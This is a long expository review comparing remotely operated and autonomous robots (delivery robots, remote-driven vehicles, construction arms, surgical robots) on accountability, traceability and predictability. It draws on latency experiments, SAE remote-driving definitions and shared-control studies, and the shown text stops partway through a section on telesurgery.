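# Remote-controlled robots and their human operators: accountability, traceability and predictability compared with autonomous robots

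## Kinds of remote control, and what accountability, traceability and predictability mean

Teleoperation means operating a machine from a distance with a person in the control loop. People use it on the seabed, in orbit, around radioactive material, in surgery and, more recently, for cars with nobody in the driver's seat. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its actions and carries them out without a person in the loop. Many machines fall between the two, so how accountable a remote operator is for a robot's actions depends on what the operator was doing at the time.

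A wheeled delivery robot in a hospital corridor has to get past a laundry cart that someone has left blocking half the width.

Under direct remote control, an operator in another building sees a cart in the robot's path on a screen, decides to pass it on the left and pushes a joystick. The joystick controls every movement of the wheels. The operator stops the robot by letting go of the joystick. If the connection drops, only a stop function built into the robot can stop it.

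Under shared control, the operator still steers, but the robot also has distance sensors, and its software turns the wheels away when the cart comes too close. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, sort robots into ten levels by who senses, plans and acts. They call this level assisted teleoperation, in which the human and the robot both sense and act, but only the human plans. Either the operator or the software can stop the robot. If the robot still clips the cart, the operator's steering and the software's correction together set the angle of the wheels.

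Under supervisory control, the operator sets a goal and software drives the robot there. The operator clicks on a point beyond the cart, and the software detects the cart, plans a path and follows it. The operator watches and can halt the robot or give it a new goal, but this is less useful when the robot is far away. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* gives the example of Mars rovers, which engineers program each day for a full day of work. The rovers are too far away for anyone on Earth to stop a wheel in mid-turn.

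In full autonomy, the robot's software finds the cart, picks a side and steers around it with nobody watching. The robot may stop itself, or a nurse may press a stop button on its casing if it has one. Classifications differ on whether a robot is still fully autonomous if a person sent it down the corridor. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* counts it as fully autonomous provided it performs each action by itself. Beer and colleagues put it one level lower, at executive control, because a person set its goal. The difference matters after an accident because the person who sent the robot is one of the people who might be held accountable.

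These labels describe a robot doing a particular task in a particular place more than the robot itself. Beer and colleagues give the example of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which is autonomous on a flat floor, only partly so if the job includes emptying the dirt bin, and useless on stairs. They also describe a numerical measure of autonomy, in which the percentage of time a robot works alone and the percentage in which a human intervenes add up to 100. A teleoperated robot scores 0 for autonomy, while a robot that selects and hands over medicines but needs a person to direct its travel might score 75. Because the score is an average over the whole job, it doesn't show who was in control in the second before a collision, which an investigator needs to know.

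### Once round the control loop

Suppose the operator has direct control. A camera on the robot films the corridor. Software on board compresses the picture, because raw sensor data are too bulky for the wireless link, and sends it to the operator's desk. There another program unpacks the picture, perhaps joins several camera views into one, and displays the result. The operator looks, picks a side and moves the stick. The desk software turns the stick's position into numbers and sends them back over the link. The robot's software unpacks them and passes them to the motors. The wheels turn, the view changes, and the process repeats. Each step takes time, so the operator is always steering by a slightly outdated picture.

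*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for cars and stresses how much software it contains. A program at the desk may connect a few points entered by the operator into a continuous path. A controller on the vehicle may block a steering command that would end in a collision. So even under direct control, the motors can receive something different from what the operator entered. Anyone reconstructing an accident needs to know the input and output of each stage of the loop, including the picture on the operator's screen, which may have been worse than the picture at the camera.

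Designers also have to decide how the operator's hand movements control the robot's. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995), a survey of the field, describes two main schemes. In position control, the robot copies the distance that the hand moves. Since the controller on the desk usually has a much shorter reach than the robot, the operator presses a button to disconnect it, moves the hand back and reconnects. In rate control, the distance the hand moves sets the robot's speed, as it did for the space shuttle's arm, and a spring returns the stick to the centre so that the operator can stop easily. Operators get confused when the robot's hand moves in a visibly different direction from their own.

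Remote control is older than the robot. Louis Brennan patented a wire-guided torpedo in 1877, and Nikola Tesla demonstrated a radio-controlled boat in 1898. The nuclear industry developed remote arms so that workers could handle radioactive material from behind shielded windows. In 1948 Raymond Goertz and Argonne National Laboratory built a pair of mechanical arms joined by steel tapes, which carried forces back to the worker's hand. In 1954 Goertz built an electric version that needed no mechanical connection. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced supervisory control in 1967. In the late 1970s, as *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* recounts, Sheridan and Verplank proposed grading machines by level of automation for underwater work.

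### Remote driving, remote assistance and the minimal risk condition

A robotaxi without a steering wheel may still get guidance from people. US regulators are letting Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles over two years, as Funk reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox has run support centres from which people guide its vehicles while the software continues to drive. Whether these people count as drivers depends on how the term is defined. The most widely used definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016.

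The standard bases its definitions on the driving task, which consists of steering, braking and accelerating in real time, watching for objects and events, responding to them, and planning manoeuvres. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform that whole task. In remote driving, a distant person performs some or all of the driving task in real time and may overrule the ADS. In remote assistance, the person gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the ADS keeps driving.

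SAE International gives two examples of remote assistance. In the first, a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot continue, and a person sends it a new path around them. In the second, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a person looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Neither helper has to react within a fraction of a second, and Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) note in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that SAE's standard sets no real-time requirement for this kind of help.

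A remote driver does not have to touch a steering wheel. In one of SAE International's examples, a person stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. The person watches for obstacles and must release the button if, for example, a dog runs into the path. Watching for obstacles is part of the driving task, so the person is a remote driver.

Shi and colleagues propose a sharper test. They divide the vehicle's own processing into sensing, planning and acting, and classify the person's role by where the human input enters. If it goes straight to the controllers, steering or brakes, the person is driving. If it enters at sensing or planning, the person is assisting, and the vehicle can still check the advice, replan or refuse. Having a steering wheel at the desk doesn't show that the operator is driving, because the operator might turn it to suggest going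 round an object, and the vehicle might use that only as a hint about the object ahead.

Researchers differ slightly on what a remote assistant may do. Bogdoll and colleagues say an assistant may recognise an object but may not pass that classification to the ADS, because classifying objects is part of driving. Shi and colleagues allow the assistant to help with sensing. Both views allow the assistant in the bag example to send an instruction to proceed, and the car drives over the bag in either case.

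Who looks after safety matters more. AVSC (2023), a best practice from an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control. BSI (2023), the vocabulary of the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the vehicle "retains full responsibility for safe operation". He saw the danger in a vehicle that misinterprets its situation and does not request help when it should.

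This holds as long as the vehicle can check the advice. Shi and colleagues describe a situation in which it cannot. An assistant declares an area drivable although the vehicle has detected an object there, and the vehicle enters conditions it was not designed for. Because of the advice, the software may disregard the object and no longer avoid collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues want continuous human monitoring in such cases. The person still counts as an assistant under their test, but a wrong answer from that person can now cause a crash.

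If no help comes, or help is not enough, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At levels 4 and 5, the two highest SAE levels of automation, the ADS must be able to reach this condition by itself. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane, depending on what has failed and where. Stopping in a live lane is safer than driving on without being able to sense the road, but some risk remains because other drivers have to avoid the car.

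A distant person can also order a vehicle to stop without driving or advising it. Shi and colleagues report a proposal to call this remote intervention, which includes starting a safe stop, releasing a vehicle to drive on and switching off its driving system. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) has a separate category of remote monitoring, with "very limited intervention possibilities". A job title such as "remote operator" could cover any of these roles.

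### The three properties

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Traceability means that an outsider can use records to reconstruct who or what caused each action. Predictability means that operators and bystanders can foresee what the machine will do next.

Accountability can mean moral responsibility, legal liability or a duty to explain what happened, and a party can have one of these without the others. Suppose the delivery robot knocks over a patient because a worn cable froze the picture on the operator's screen, and the operator had no way of noticing. The operator is hardly to blame, because on most accounts a person is morally responsible only if they knew or should have known what was happening and could have acted otherwise. The hospital may still have to pay, because legal liability follows rules about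 employers, owners and products, some of which apply without fault. The hospital, or the company that runs the robot, may also have a duty to explain the accident to the patient and the safety authorities, even if no court awards damages.

Technical roles do not settle these questions. SAE International warns that "driver" and "operator" may mean something different in law. It also assigns roles according to a system's design, not a person's performance, so a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver. This rule is reasonable for classifying roles, but using it to assign blame would require a further argument about whether the design let the person do the job at all.

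As Beer and colleagues observe, and few dispute, a robot cannot itself be accountable, so people must be responsible for catching its errors. Koopman's remark about the vehicle's full responsibility must therefore refer to the people and companies behind the vehicle. Beer and colleagues also cite experiments suggesting that people's sense of this duty changes easily. In one, people who had to justify their performance overlooked fewer errors by an automated system than people who did not. In another, a robot helped people with a Lego assembly task, and those who perceived it as more autonomous blamed themselves less for mistakes. These were low-stakes tasks, and the second experiment measured how people felt about their errors, not who had caused them. Still, the results give a reason to name the accountable person in advance. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends this for robots in medical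 care. Its rubric has clinicians report who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable, because a single autonomy label can hide the differences.

Accountability, traceability and predictability can each exist without the other two. A delivery company that accepts liability for all damage its robots do is accountable for them, even if they keep no records and choose routes that surprise its engineers. An abandoned robot with a perfect log of every sensor reading and motor command is traceable, even if nobody could have foreseen its last turn and its maker has dissolved, leaving nobody to answer for it. A home-made cart that shuttles along a rail at walking pace is perfectly predictable, even if it has no memory and nobody knows who owns it.

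### The simple case for teleoperation

The argument for keeping a person at the controls has three parts. A known person chose the act, so somebody can answer for it. The command passed through a computer, which can log it. And the robot does only what the operator commands, so it will not surprise the person in charge. With autonomous robots, some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

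Remote control does not guarantee accountability, traceability or predictability. The operator decides on the basis of a picture and may have little real control. If so, the operator risks becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A computer that can log commands may not do so, or its owner may keep the log private. Even the simplest equipment can move in ways nobody commanded. The National Research Council notes that operator, controller and robot arm can each be stable alone but become unstable when joined, particularly when the arm feeds forces back to the operator's hand. The arm may then shake.

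The operator's knowledge does not help the nurse in the corridor either, because she cannot see the operator's face or hands. She may find it easier to anticipate a robot programmed to always pass obstacles on the left than one whose operator picks a side each time.

With those reservations, this is what one would expect of each kind of control before looking at any cases:

| Kind of control | Accountability | Traceability | Predictability |
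|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control | Points to the operator and the employer | Good, if someone keeps the commands and the video as displayed | Good for the operator while picture and link are good; uncertain for bystanders |
| Shared control | Divided between the operator and the software's maker | Needs human input and software correction on one clock | The robot may depart from the command |
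| Supervisory control | Operator answers for the goal and for failing to step in | The goal is easy to log; the path needs the software's records | Destination known, route less so |
| Full autonomy | Falls on maker, owner or whoever deployed the robot | Rests on the machine's own records | Depends on how regular and well tested the software is |

A machine can change rows within a single trip. In another of SAE International's examples, a driverless delivery vehicle on a closed campus has a failure and parks at the roadside, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard. Beer and colleagues treat this switching as a separate design problem, because the person has to notice that they are now responsible for a function. If the vehicle hits something around the time of the handover, the log has to record when control passed and whether the operator knew.

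## Experiments on delay and on remote versus automatic control

A person driving a radio-controlled car around a living room can predict its movements well. The same push on the stick always turns the wheels by the same amount, so the driver can plan a turn. The car is also in view, so the driver can correct the turn straight away. An operator controlling a robot from another building also needs prompt feedback and a fixed mapping from command to motion.

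The mapping is the easier of the two to provide. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes two kinds of mapping for robot arms. Under absolute mapping, each position of the operator's hand corresponds to one position of the robot's hand until someone changes the calibration. Relative mapping works like the position control described earlier. The operator can reconnect the controller with the hand in a new place, so the same hand position can correspond to different robot positions within one task, but the rule stays the same and operators learn it.

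Latency delays the operator's view of the robot's movements, though each command still produces the same movement. If an operator moves a gripper towards a cup, the picture still shows it short of the cup when it has arrived, so the operator keeps pushing and overshoots. The operator then pulls back for too long, and the gripper ends up short of the cup again. After a few rounds of this, many people stop steering continuously and instead make a small movement, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make the next one.

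Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied this problem four years before they introduced supervisory control. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple task with a delayed manipulator and found that they could sometimes predict the completion time from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, added more complex tasks. Most operators adopted the "move-and-wait" strategy without instruction, and their completion time depended on how much they could do blind before they had to stop and look. In its simplest form the relationship is:

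time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

A job that takes 20 s without delay and requires eight waits would take about 46 s with a delay of 3 s and a reaction time of 0.2 s. An operator on Earth faces roughly this delay when controlling a robot on the Moon.

Move and wait therefore makes a delayed robot slow but fairly predictable, as long as its surroundings don't change while the operator waits. A car in moving traffic, unlike an arm over a workbench, cannot pause. Ferrell called the strategy effective, but *Prescient whole-body teleoperation of humanoid robots* (Penco, Mouret and Ivaldi, 2021) cites later experiments in which it was not effective even with delays of around 0.3 s.

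### How far a vehicle travels before a command takes effect

A remote driver faces delay in both directions. Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti (2021), in *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles*, call the time from the camera to the operator's monitor glass latency, and the time from the operator's pedals to the vehicle's brakes actuator latency. Suppose a cyclist pulls out in front of the car. The car keeps its old speed while the picture travels to the operator, while the operator reacts and while the brake command travels back, so:

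distance before braking = speed × (round-trip latency + reaction time)

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a vehicle travels 4.0 m during a round-trip delay of 0.3 s, about the length of a small car. It travels another 13.4 m during a human reaction time of 1 s. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, calculated in the table for hard braking at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Latency of 0.3 s | Reaction of 1 s | Braking | Total |
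|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 4.0 m | 13.4 m | 12.8 m | 30.2 m |
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 7.2 m |

In a single emergency stop, the link delay adds much less distance (4.0 m) than the operator's reaction time (13.4 m). Software on the vehicle that detects the cyclist and brakes without waiting for the operator avoids the 4.0 m and most of the 13.4 m.

The delay also affects how an investigator should read the records. The vehicle's log will show the brakes coming on 1.3 s after the cyclist appeared, which makes the operator look slow. A timed recording of the operator's screen and pedal would show that the operator reacted in 1 s. Without a record of the latency at that moment, investigators may blame the operator for 0.3 s of delay that came from the link and is the responsibility of whoever chose to drive at 30 mph over it.

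A round trip of 0.3 s is plausible on a mobile network. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, cite an average network latency of 82 ms on urban drives in the United States, and a separate report of values up to 358 ms. With remote-driving software developed in Munich, the video alone took 150 to 200 ms to reach the operator's screen over 4G. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, measured networks from moving cars in Germany and concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but conditions varied too much to rely on it at all times.

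The network causes only part of the total delay. For a robot with several moving parts, the Maniformer team adds up the delays from the command link, the processing, the slowest moving part that the task needs, and the video. If the arm responds in 80 ms and the gripper in 150 ms, a faster arm does not reduce the delay in a task that needs both. Software can also add far more delay than its running time. The team found filters for smoothing out the shaking of the operator's hand that took less than 0.01 ms to run but made the robot's motion lag by more than 200 ms at some speeds of movement.

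### Why late corrections can grow

Braking takes a single command. Steering is a continuous series of corrections, and there a delay can do more harm than the distances suggest.

When the car weaves gently about the middle of its lane, the operator sees it drift right and steers left. A prompt correction brings the car back, but if the correction arrives half a weaving cycle late, the car has already swung to the left and is pushed further left. The next correction is larger and equally late, so the weaving grows.

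Engineers measure this lateness as an angle, with a full weave equal to 2π radians. Two quantities determine how much delay the operator and car together can tolerate. The crossover frequency is the rate of weaving at which each correction is as large as the deviation that caused it. Faster weaves produce weaker corrections and die out. The phase margin is the extra lateness, as an angle, that would make corrections at the crossover frequency half a weave late.

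A delay of τ seconds shifts a weave of frequency ω by ω × τ radians without changing its size. It uses up the whole phase margin when ω × τ equals that margin, which gives:

tolerable extra delay = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency

If the phase margin is 0.785 radians (an eighth of a full weave) and the crossover frequency is 3 radians per second (one weave every 2.1 s), the tolerable extra delay is 0.785 ÷ 3, or about 0.26 s. A longer delay makes the weaving grow. With a slightly shorter delay, the weaving still dies away, but slowly, so the car becomes unpleasant to steer well before it becomes unstable.

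These values are illustrative, and people adapt, unlike a fixed controller. An operator who corrects more gently, halving the crossover frequency with the same phase margin, can tolerate a delay of about 0.52 s but will return to the lane more slowly. Driving faster lowers the tolerable delay. In the simple car model that Saparia and colleagues use, the rate of turning for a given wheel angle rises in proportion to speed, so the same movement of the steering wheel is a stronger correction at 30 mph than at 10 mph, which raises the crossover frequency. No single delay can therefore be the safe limit for every vehicle and speed.

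The formula also implies that a delay is equally harmful on the way to the robot and on the way back. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, Luck and colleagues found this in a 2006 experiment with ground robots. The length of the delay affected how long the task took, but its direction made no difference, and the operators noticed none.

### What happened when researchers added delay

In the Maniformer experiment, operators moved a simulated robot's hand to random positions and orientations as fast as they could. The targets measured 2, 4 or 8 cm, and the system's baseline latency was about 33 ms. For the 2 cm target, the average time was about 13 s with no added delay, 26 s with 200 ms added and 62 s with 800 ms added.

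Delay causes the most trouble with small targets because the hand keeps moving during the delay, covering a distance equal to its speed times the delay. A hand moving at 10 cm/s travels 2 cm in 200 ms. Starting from the middle of a target 2 cm wide, it would end up 1 cm outside the edge, but it would still be inside a target 8 cm wide. Delay matters in remote surgery for the same reason, even though the instruments move slowly.

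Waiting alone is unlikely to explain the 62 s. With a delay of 0.8 s and a reaction time of 0.2 s, each wait lasts 1 s, so the extra 49 s would require 49 waits for a single target. The team also reports overshooting and corrections in the wrong direction, which probably took up much of the time. Reducing latency below about 100 ms made little difference. The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only ten trials, but a doubling at 200 ms is a large effect for a delay that many networks produce.

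In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten volunteers, with an average age of 23, who used a joystick to drive a simulated mobile robot along a route with delays of 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms. As the delay increased, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the path. Comparing each delay with the next, the researchers first found significant changes in speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 ms, in a pattern that the researchers associate with mental effort, so people may have been working harder to compensate before their driving got worse. The researchers suggest a maximum delay of 400 ms, which seems high given that accuracy had already fallen at 300 ms. A larger group might have shown a significant change at a shorter delay.

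People often quote a latency figure of 300 ms for road vehicles. It comes from a simulator study that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019, which later became part of Neumeier's dissertation. Twenty-eight people drove with 0, 150 or 300 ms of constant added latency on a long road, a winding course, a course around pylons and a parking task. Their driving was not significantly worse at 150 ms than with no added latency. At 300 ms it was clearly worse, particularly around the pylons, though people often coped at low speed or in simpler tasks. The study did not test delays between 150 and 300 ms, so performance could have begun to fall anywhere in that range. Because driving had already worsened at 300 ms, that figure is a poor choice as a safe limit.

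Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested more delays. Twenty licensed drivers each steered a simulated car through a double lane change marked by 30 cones, five times at each of seven delays from 0 to 900 ms. The researchers also put the threshold at 300 ms, because drivers hit more cones at longer delays. Their steering results suggest a higher threshold. At 400 ms, the drivers' distance from the centre of the course did not differ significantly from their distance without delay, but at 500 ms it was significantly greater, by about 60%.

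Drivers in this experiment took 5.4 s to complete the course without delay and 6.6 s with a delay of 300 ms, but only 5.7 s at 500 ms. Lim and colleagues think the drivers gave up some safety to reach the end. The mobile-robot operators, by contrast, slowed down as the delay grew. Because the two results differ, a pedestrian cannot count on a remote driver to drive more cautiously over a bad connection.

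These thresholds are difficult to compare because a system can have delay even when the experimenters add none. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues measured 413 ms in their simulator between a turn of the steering wheel and its effect on the screen, before adding any delay. Their 25 participants still drove through simulated roadworks, pedestrian crossings and a faulty level crossing, mostly at low speed, although even the condition with no added delay was unacceptable on the usual reading of the 300 ms rule.

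Participants reversed their steering more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms, as the theory predicts. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. With sharper video, the average speed at 300 ms of added delay stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. Average speed is therefore a weak safety measure, since a driver can maintain it while making more corrections and perhaps having more crashes.

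### Remote, semi-automatic and automatic control on the same robot

A comparison of remote and automatic control has to use the same machine and the same task. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, using a pair of robot arms that drilled holes, placed brackets and fastened screws on a mock building façade in a laboratory.

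Under remote control, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and moved the arms with handheld controllers. Under semi-automatic control, the operator chose the target and brought the tool near it, and software handled the precise alignment and the drilling or fastening. In automatic mode, someone started the program, and the robot followed preset waypoints to predefined targets and used a camera to correct its aim. This mode was conventional automation with fixed rules and could not replan. Ten novices made 100 attempts at each task in each of the remote and semi-automatic modes, and the automatic robot made 100 attempts by itself. The times are averages over successful attempts.

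| Task | Remote control | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 53% success, 93 s | 82% success, 39 s | 96% success, 15 s |
| Placing a bracket | 4% success, 199 s | 81% success, 74 s | 97% success, 41 s |
| Fastening a screw | 3% success, 231 s | 68% success, 110 s | 93% success, 58 s |

The remote times for brackets and screws come from only four and three successes, too few to be reliable. Even the 53% success rate for remote drilling overstates performance, because any measurable hole counted as a success. The remotely drilled holes averaged 31 mm deep against a target of 50 mm. Novices also found remote drilling harder, rating it 61.7 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 32.9 for semi-automatic drilling. Higher scores mean more effort and frustration.

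The automatic robot was also more predictable, in that its results varied less. Its drilling times had a standard deviation of 2 s, compared with almost 19 s under remote control. An engineer planning the day's work, or a worker waiting nearby, would have had a much better idea of when the automatic arm would finish.

Delay cannot explain the poor remote results. Commands took an average of 45 ms to reach the robot, and the arms could move at no more than 0.15 m/s under remote control, so they travelled less than 7 mm in that time. The operators' poor view and inexperience are better explanations. The brackets lay on the far side of a concrete plate, so the operator had to turn an arm through a large angle with a limited view of it. Each novice had 20 minutes to get used to the headset and three practice attempts per task.

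Practice and better controls can improve such results considerably. The Maniformer team followed six operators for five to seven weeks, and their output rose to between 2 and 4.5 times its initial level. When the team let operators control several parts of a robot at once instead of switching between them, the median time for picking an object off the floor and placing it on a table fell from 36 s to 17 s. An experienced operator in the same laboratory opened a door remotely in at least 83% of attempts in every control mode. The robot and task were different, but this suggests that the 3% and 4% in the construction study reflect novices' use of that set-up more than remote control in general.

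The automatic robot was working in the conditions it was built for, with its camera calibrated, the fixture secured and its vision software trained on similar concrete. The researchers then repeated the drilling with disturbances. With a quarter of the target area hidden, the automatic robot succeeded in 91% of attempts and semi-automatic control in 81%. With half hidden, the figures were 56% and 77%, and with three quarters hidden, they were 33% and 73%. Semi-automatic control also did better in dim light and with moving objects in the workspace, because the operator could reinterpret the scene and try again.

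A real façade may combine bad light, obstructions and moving workers, and Chen, Xu and colleagues did not test a displaced target or a tilted wall. The 96% is therefore a fair estimate only for repetitive work in a controlled place, not for a building site. The researchers did not repeat pure remote control under the disturbances, so the experiment does not show whether an operator without software help would have done better than the automatic robot in those conditions.

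A further drilling experiment shows which steps suit a person. The researchers first had the operator only select the target, then added the approach, the fine alignment, the drilling and finally the withdrawal of the drill. Success was 96% with no operator, 92% when the operator selected the target and 88% when the operator also made the approach. When the operator took over fine alignment as well, success dropped to 72% and the hole's average tilt rose from 3 to 12 degrees. Under semi-automatic control in the main experiment, the operator also performed three of the five steps, but success was 82%. That operator withdrew the drill but left the alignment to software, and could recover more freely from errors. So the share of steps that a person performs does not reliably predict performance, just as a percentage score for autonomy did not reliably indicate who controlled the delivery robot.

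Stroppa, Selvaggio and colleagues (2021) saw a similar trend with a soft robot arm that grows like a plant stem and can retract. Two experts and two novices used it to move foam cubes in six control modes, and performance improved as the robot took over more of the work. The study had only four participants and one easy task, so it is closer to a demonstration than a test.

### Remedies and their price

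Lowering the speed changes the operator's control least. Neumeier designed an algorithm that suggests a lower speed as latency rises, taking into account braking distance, the gap to the vehicle ahead and curves in the road. The stopping distances above show that the reduction can be small. A driver sitting in the car at 30 mph needs about 26 m to stop. A remote driver with the same reaction time and brakes, but a delay of 0.3 s, can stop within that distance from about 27 mph. Steering around obstacles may need a larger reduction. If the system enforces the limit, the operator also needs to know at what point the accelerator will stop working as expected.

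A predictive display changes what the operator sees without altering the operator's commands. In the usual version, as Penco and colleagues explain, the operator controls a simulated robot that responds immediately, while the real robot receives the same commands later. For a car, software can draw the vehicle's predicted current position over the delayed video. Earlier versions assumed that speed and wheel angle would stay constant during the delay. Saparia and colleagues instead use the path that the vehicle's controller has already planned, so the prediction accounts for braking and turning.

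Such a display can predict the car's own motion much better than the motion of other road users. If a cyclist pulls out, the operator still sees it only when the new picture arrives, so the prediction does not recover the lost 4 m. The prediction can also be wrong, and the operator may then steer correctly for the position shown on an inaccurate display. An investigator would need the prediction the operator saw, as well as the original video.

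Shared control goes further by changing the operator's command. In the system that Saparia and colleagues propose, software on the car repeatedly calculates the best steering and speed for the next moments. It keeps these close to the operator's commands, while a growing penalty keeps the car away from obstacles. The software also incurs a high penalty if it departs from the operator's steering by more than a set limit. A shaded cone on the operator's screen shows where the car might go. Because the software determines the final command, the car may go around a gap that the driver steers towards. The researchers tested the system with a formula in place of a human operator, so the test does not show how real drivers would react to the corrections.

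Another method blends the two commands:

final command = α × operator's command + (1 − α) × software's command

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır (2018), in *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency*, tested this with 12 volunteers who drove a small robot around an obstacle and through a doorway with delays of 0.5, 1 and 2 s. The delay slowed them, but they got through. In informal trials without the software, the researchers found the delayed robot almost impossible to control accurately. In a second study, 14 people drove a larger robot with a weak wireless connection and a faulty motion sensor. Everyone reached the goal without a collision, but blending made no significant difference to their times. The evidence that blending helps therefore comes mainly from the informal trials.

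Volunteers complained that near the goal the software worked against their attempts to correct the robot's heading, and that their corrections had little effect. This was partly because the formula for α gives the operator less influence the more the operator's command differs from the software's. The operator loses a quarter of the available influence at half the permitted difference, and all of it at the full difference. This is useful when a delayed picture leads the operator to make a mistake, but harmful when the software is wrong, and some volunteers saw it choose a route they knew was mistaken.

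Blending can produce a movement that neither side chose. If the operator steers left around a post while the software steers equally far right, and α is 0.5, the blended command sends the robot straight at the post. A good system will detect the post and replan, but a log of only the final command would not show why the robot had headed for it.

Chen, Xu and colleagues use stricter rules that would make such a case easier to reconstruct. The operator's and the software's shares of control stay fixed within each stage of a task and change only at defined events, such as stable contact with the wall. If the operator presses a grip button, their command completely replaces the blended one, but limits on speed, force and workspace still apply, and an emergency stop overrides everything. With a record of the stage, the button presses and both commands, an investigator could work out whose command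 moved the arm.

Sometimes the software has to let the robot give way. Maniformer compared a stiff arm, which tries to reach exactly the commanded position, with a compliant arm, which yields when it meets resistance. In 30 attempts each at opening a door, the stiff arm succeeded 83% of the time and the compliant arm every time. In representative runs, the peak force was 121 newtons with the stiff arm and 35 newtons with the compliant one. The compliant arm follows the operator's command less exactly, but most operators would probably accept that to avoid damaging the door.

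*Still Not Solved* (2022), a review of research on operators' interfaces, describes how a robot that acts on its own initiative can leave operators unsure whether a movement came from the robot or from their command. If the movement was a mistake, an operator who is unsure of its source cannot learn from it or give a reliable account of it afterwards.

Penco and colleagues took prediction furthest, by having the humanoid robot iCub carry out movements before the operator's commands for them arrived. The operator wore a motion-capture suit and a headset. The software had learned from examples how people reach for a bottle or pick up a box, and after about a second of movement it recognised the task and predicted how the operator would continue. To make the delayed video match the operator's present movements, it had to predict ahead by the whole round-trip delay. With delays of up to 2 s,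 the operator reached for bottles and moved boxes successfully. On recorded movements, the predicted hand position was typically about 2 cm off in each direction at first, and less than 1 cm off once the software had seen half of the movement.

Prediction works here because people reach for a bottle in much the same way each time. If the operator sees a child's hand beside the bottle and stops, the robot may already have completed the reach. The command log would show that the robot continued past the point where the operator stopped, and only a record of the software's predictions would explain why.

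## Remote surgery: one surgeon, one robot

A surgeon at a robotic console works under much better conditions than the novices who drilled and fastened screws on the mock façade. The surgeon has years of training, could lose their licence, sees a magnified three-dimensional image, and controls one robot for one patient until the operation ends. If human control secures accountability anywhere, it should do so here. In most robotic operations the console is also in the operating room, so the surgeon can walk to the table. In remote surgery, or telesurgery, the console is in another hospital, sometimes on another continent.

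### From the hand to the instrument

With Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the best-known robot of this kind, the surgeon looks into a viewer and moves two handles. Sensors measure the position of the handles, and a computer calculates where the tips of the instruments inside the patient should go. This is position control. A pedal disconnects the handles.

Software scales down the surgeon's hand movements before sending them to the motors. At a ratio of 3 to 1, a hand movement of 15 mm moves the instrument by 5 mm, and a slip of 3 mm becomes a slip of 1 mm. Scaling also reduces how far the instrument travels during a delay, because the instrument moves more slowly than the hand. If the hand moves at 30 mm/s and the instrument at 10 mm/s, the instrument travels 1.6 mm during a delay of 155 ms, compared with 4.7 mm without scaling.

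Tremor filtering removes the small, fast shaking of the hand, about ten times a second, and lets slower, deliberate movements through. *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002) explains that a magnified picture magnifies the tremor too, so a surgeon without a filter has to work more slowly. The instrument therefore never copies the hand exactly, but the difference follows fixed rules, and the surgeon still decides where to cut.

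The da Vinci also has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is at the viewer. If the surgeon turns away to speak to a nurse, the instruments stop following the handles. The sensor cannot detect whether a surgeon at the viewer is paying attention.

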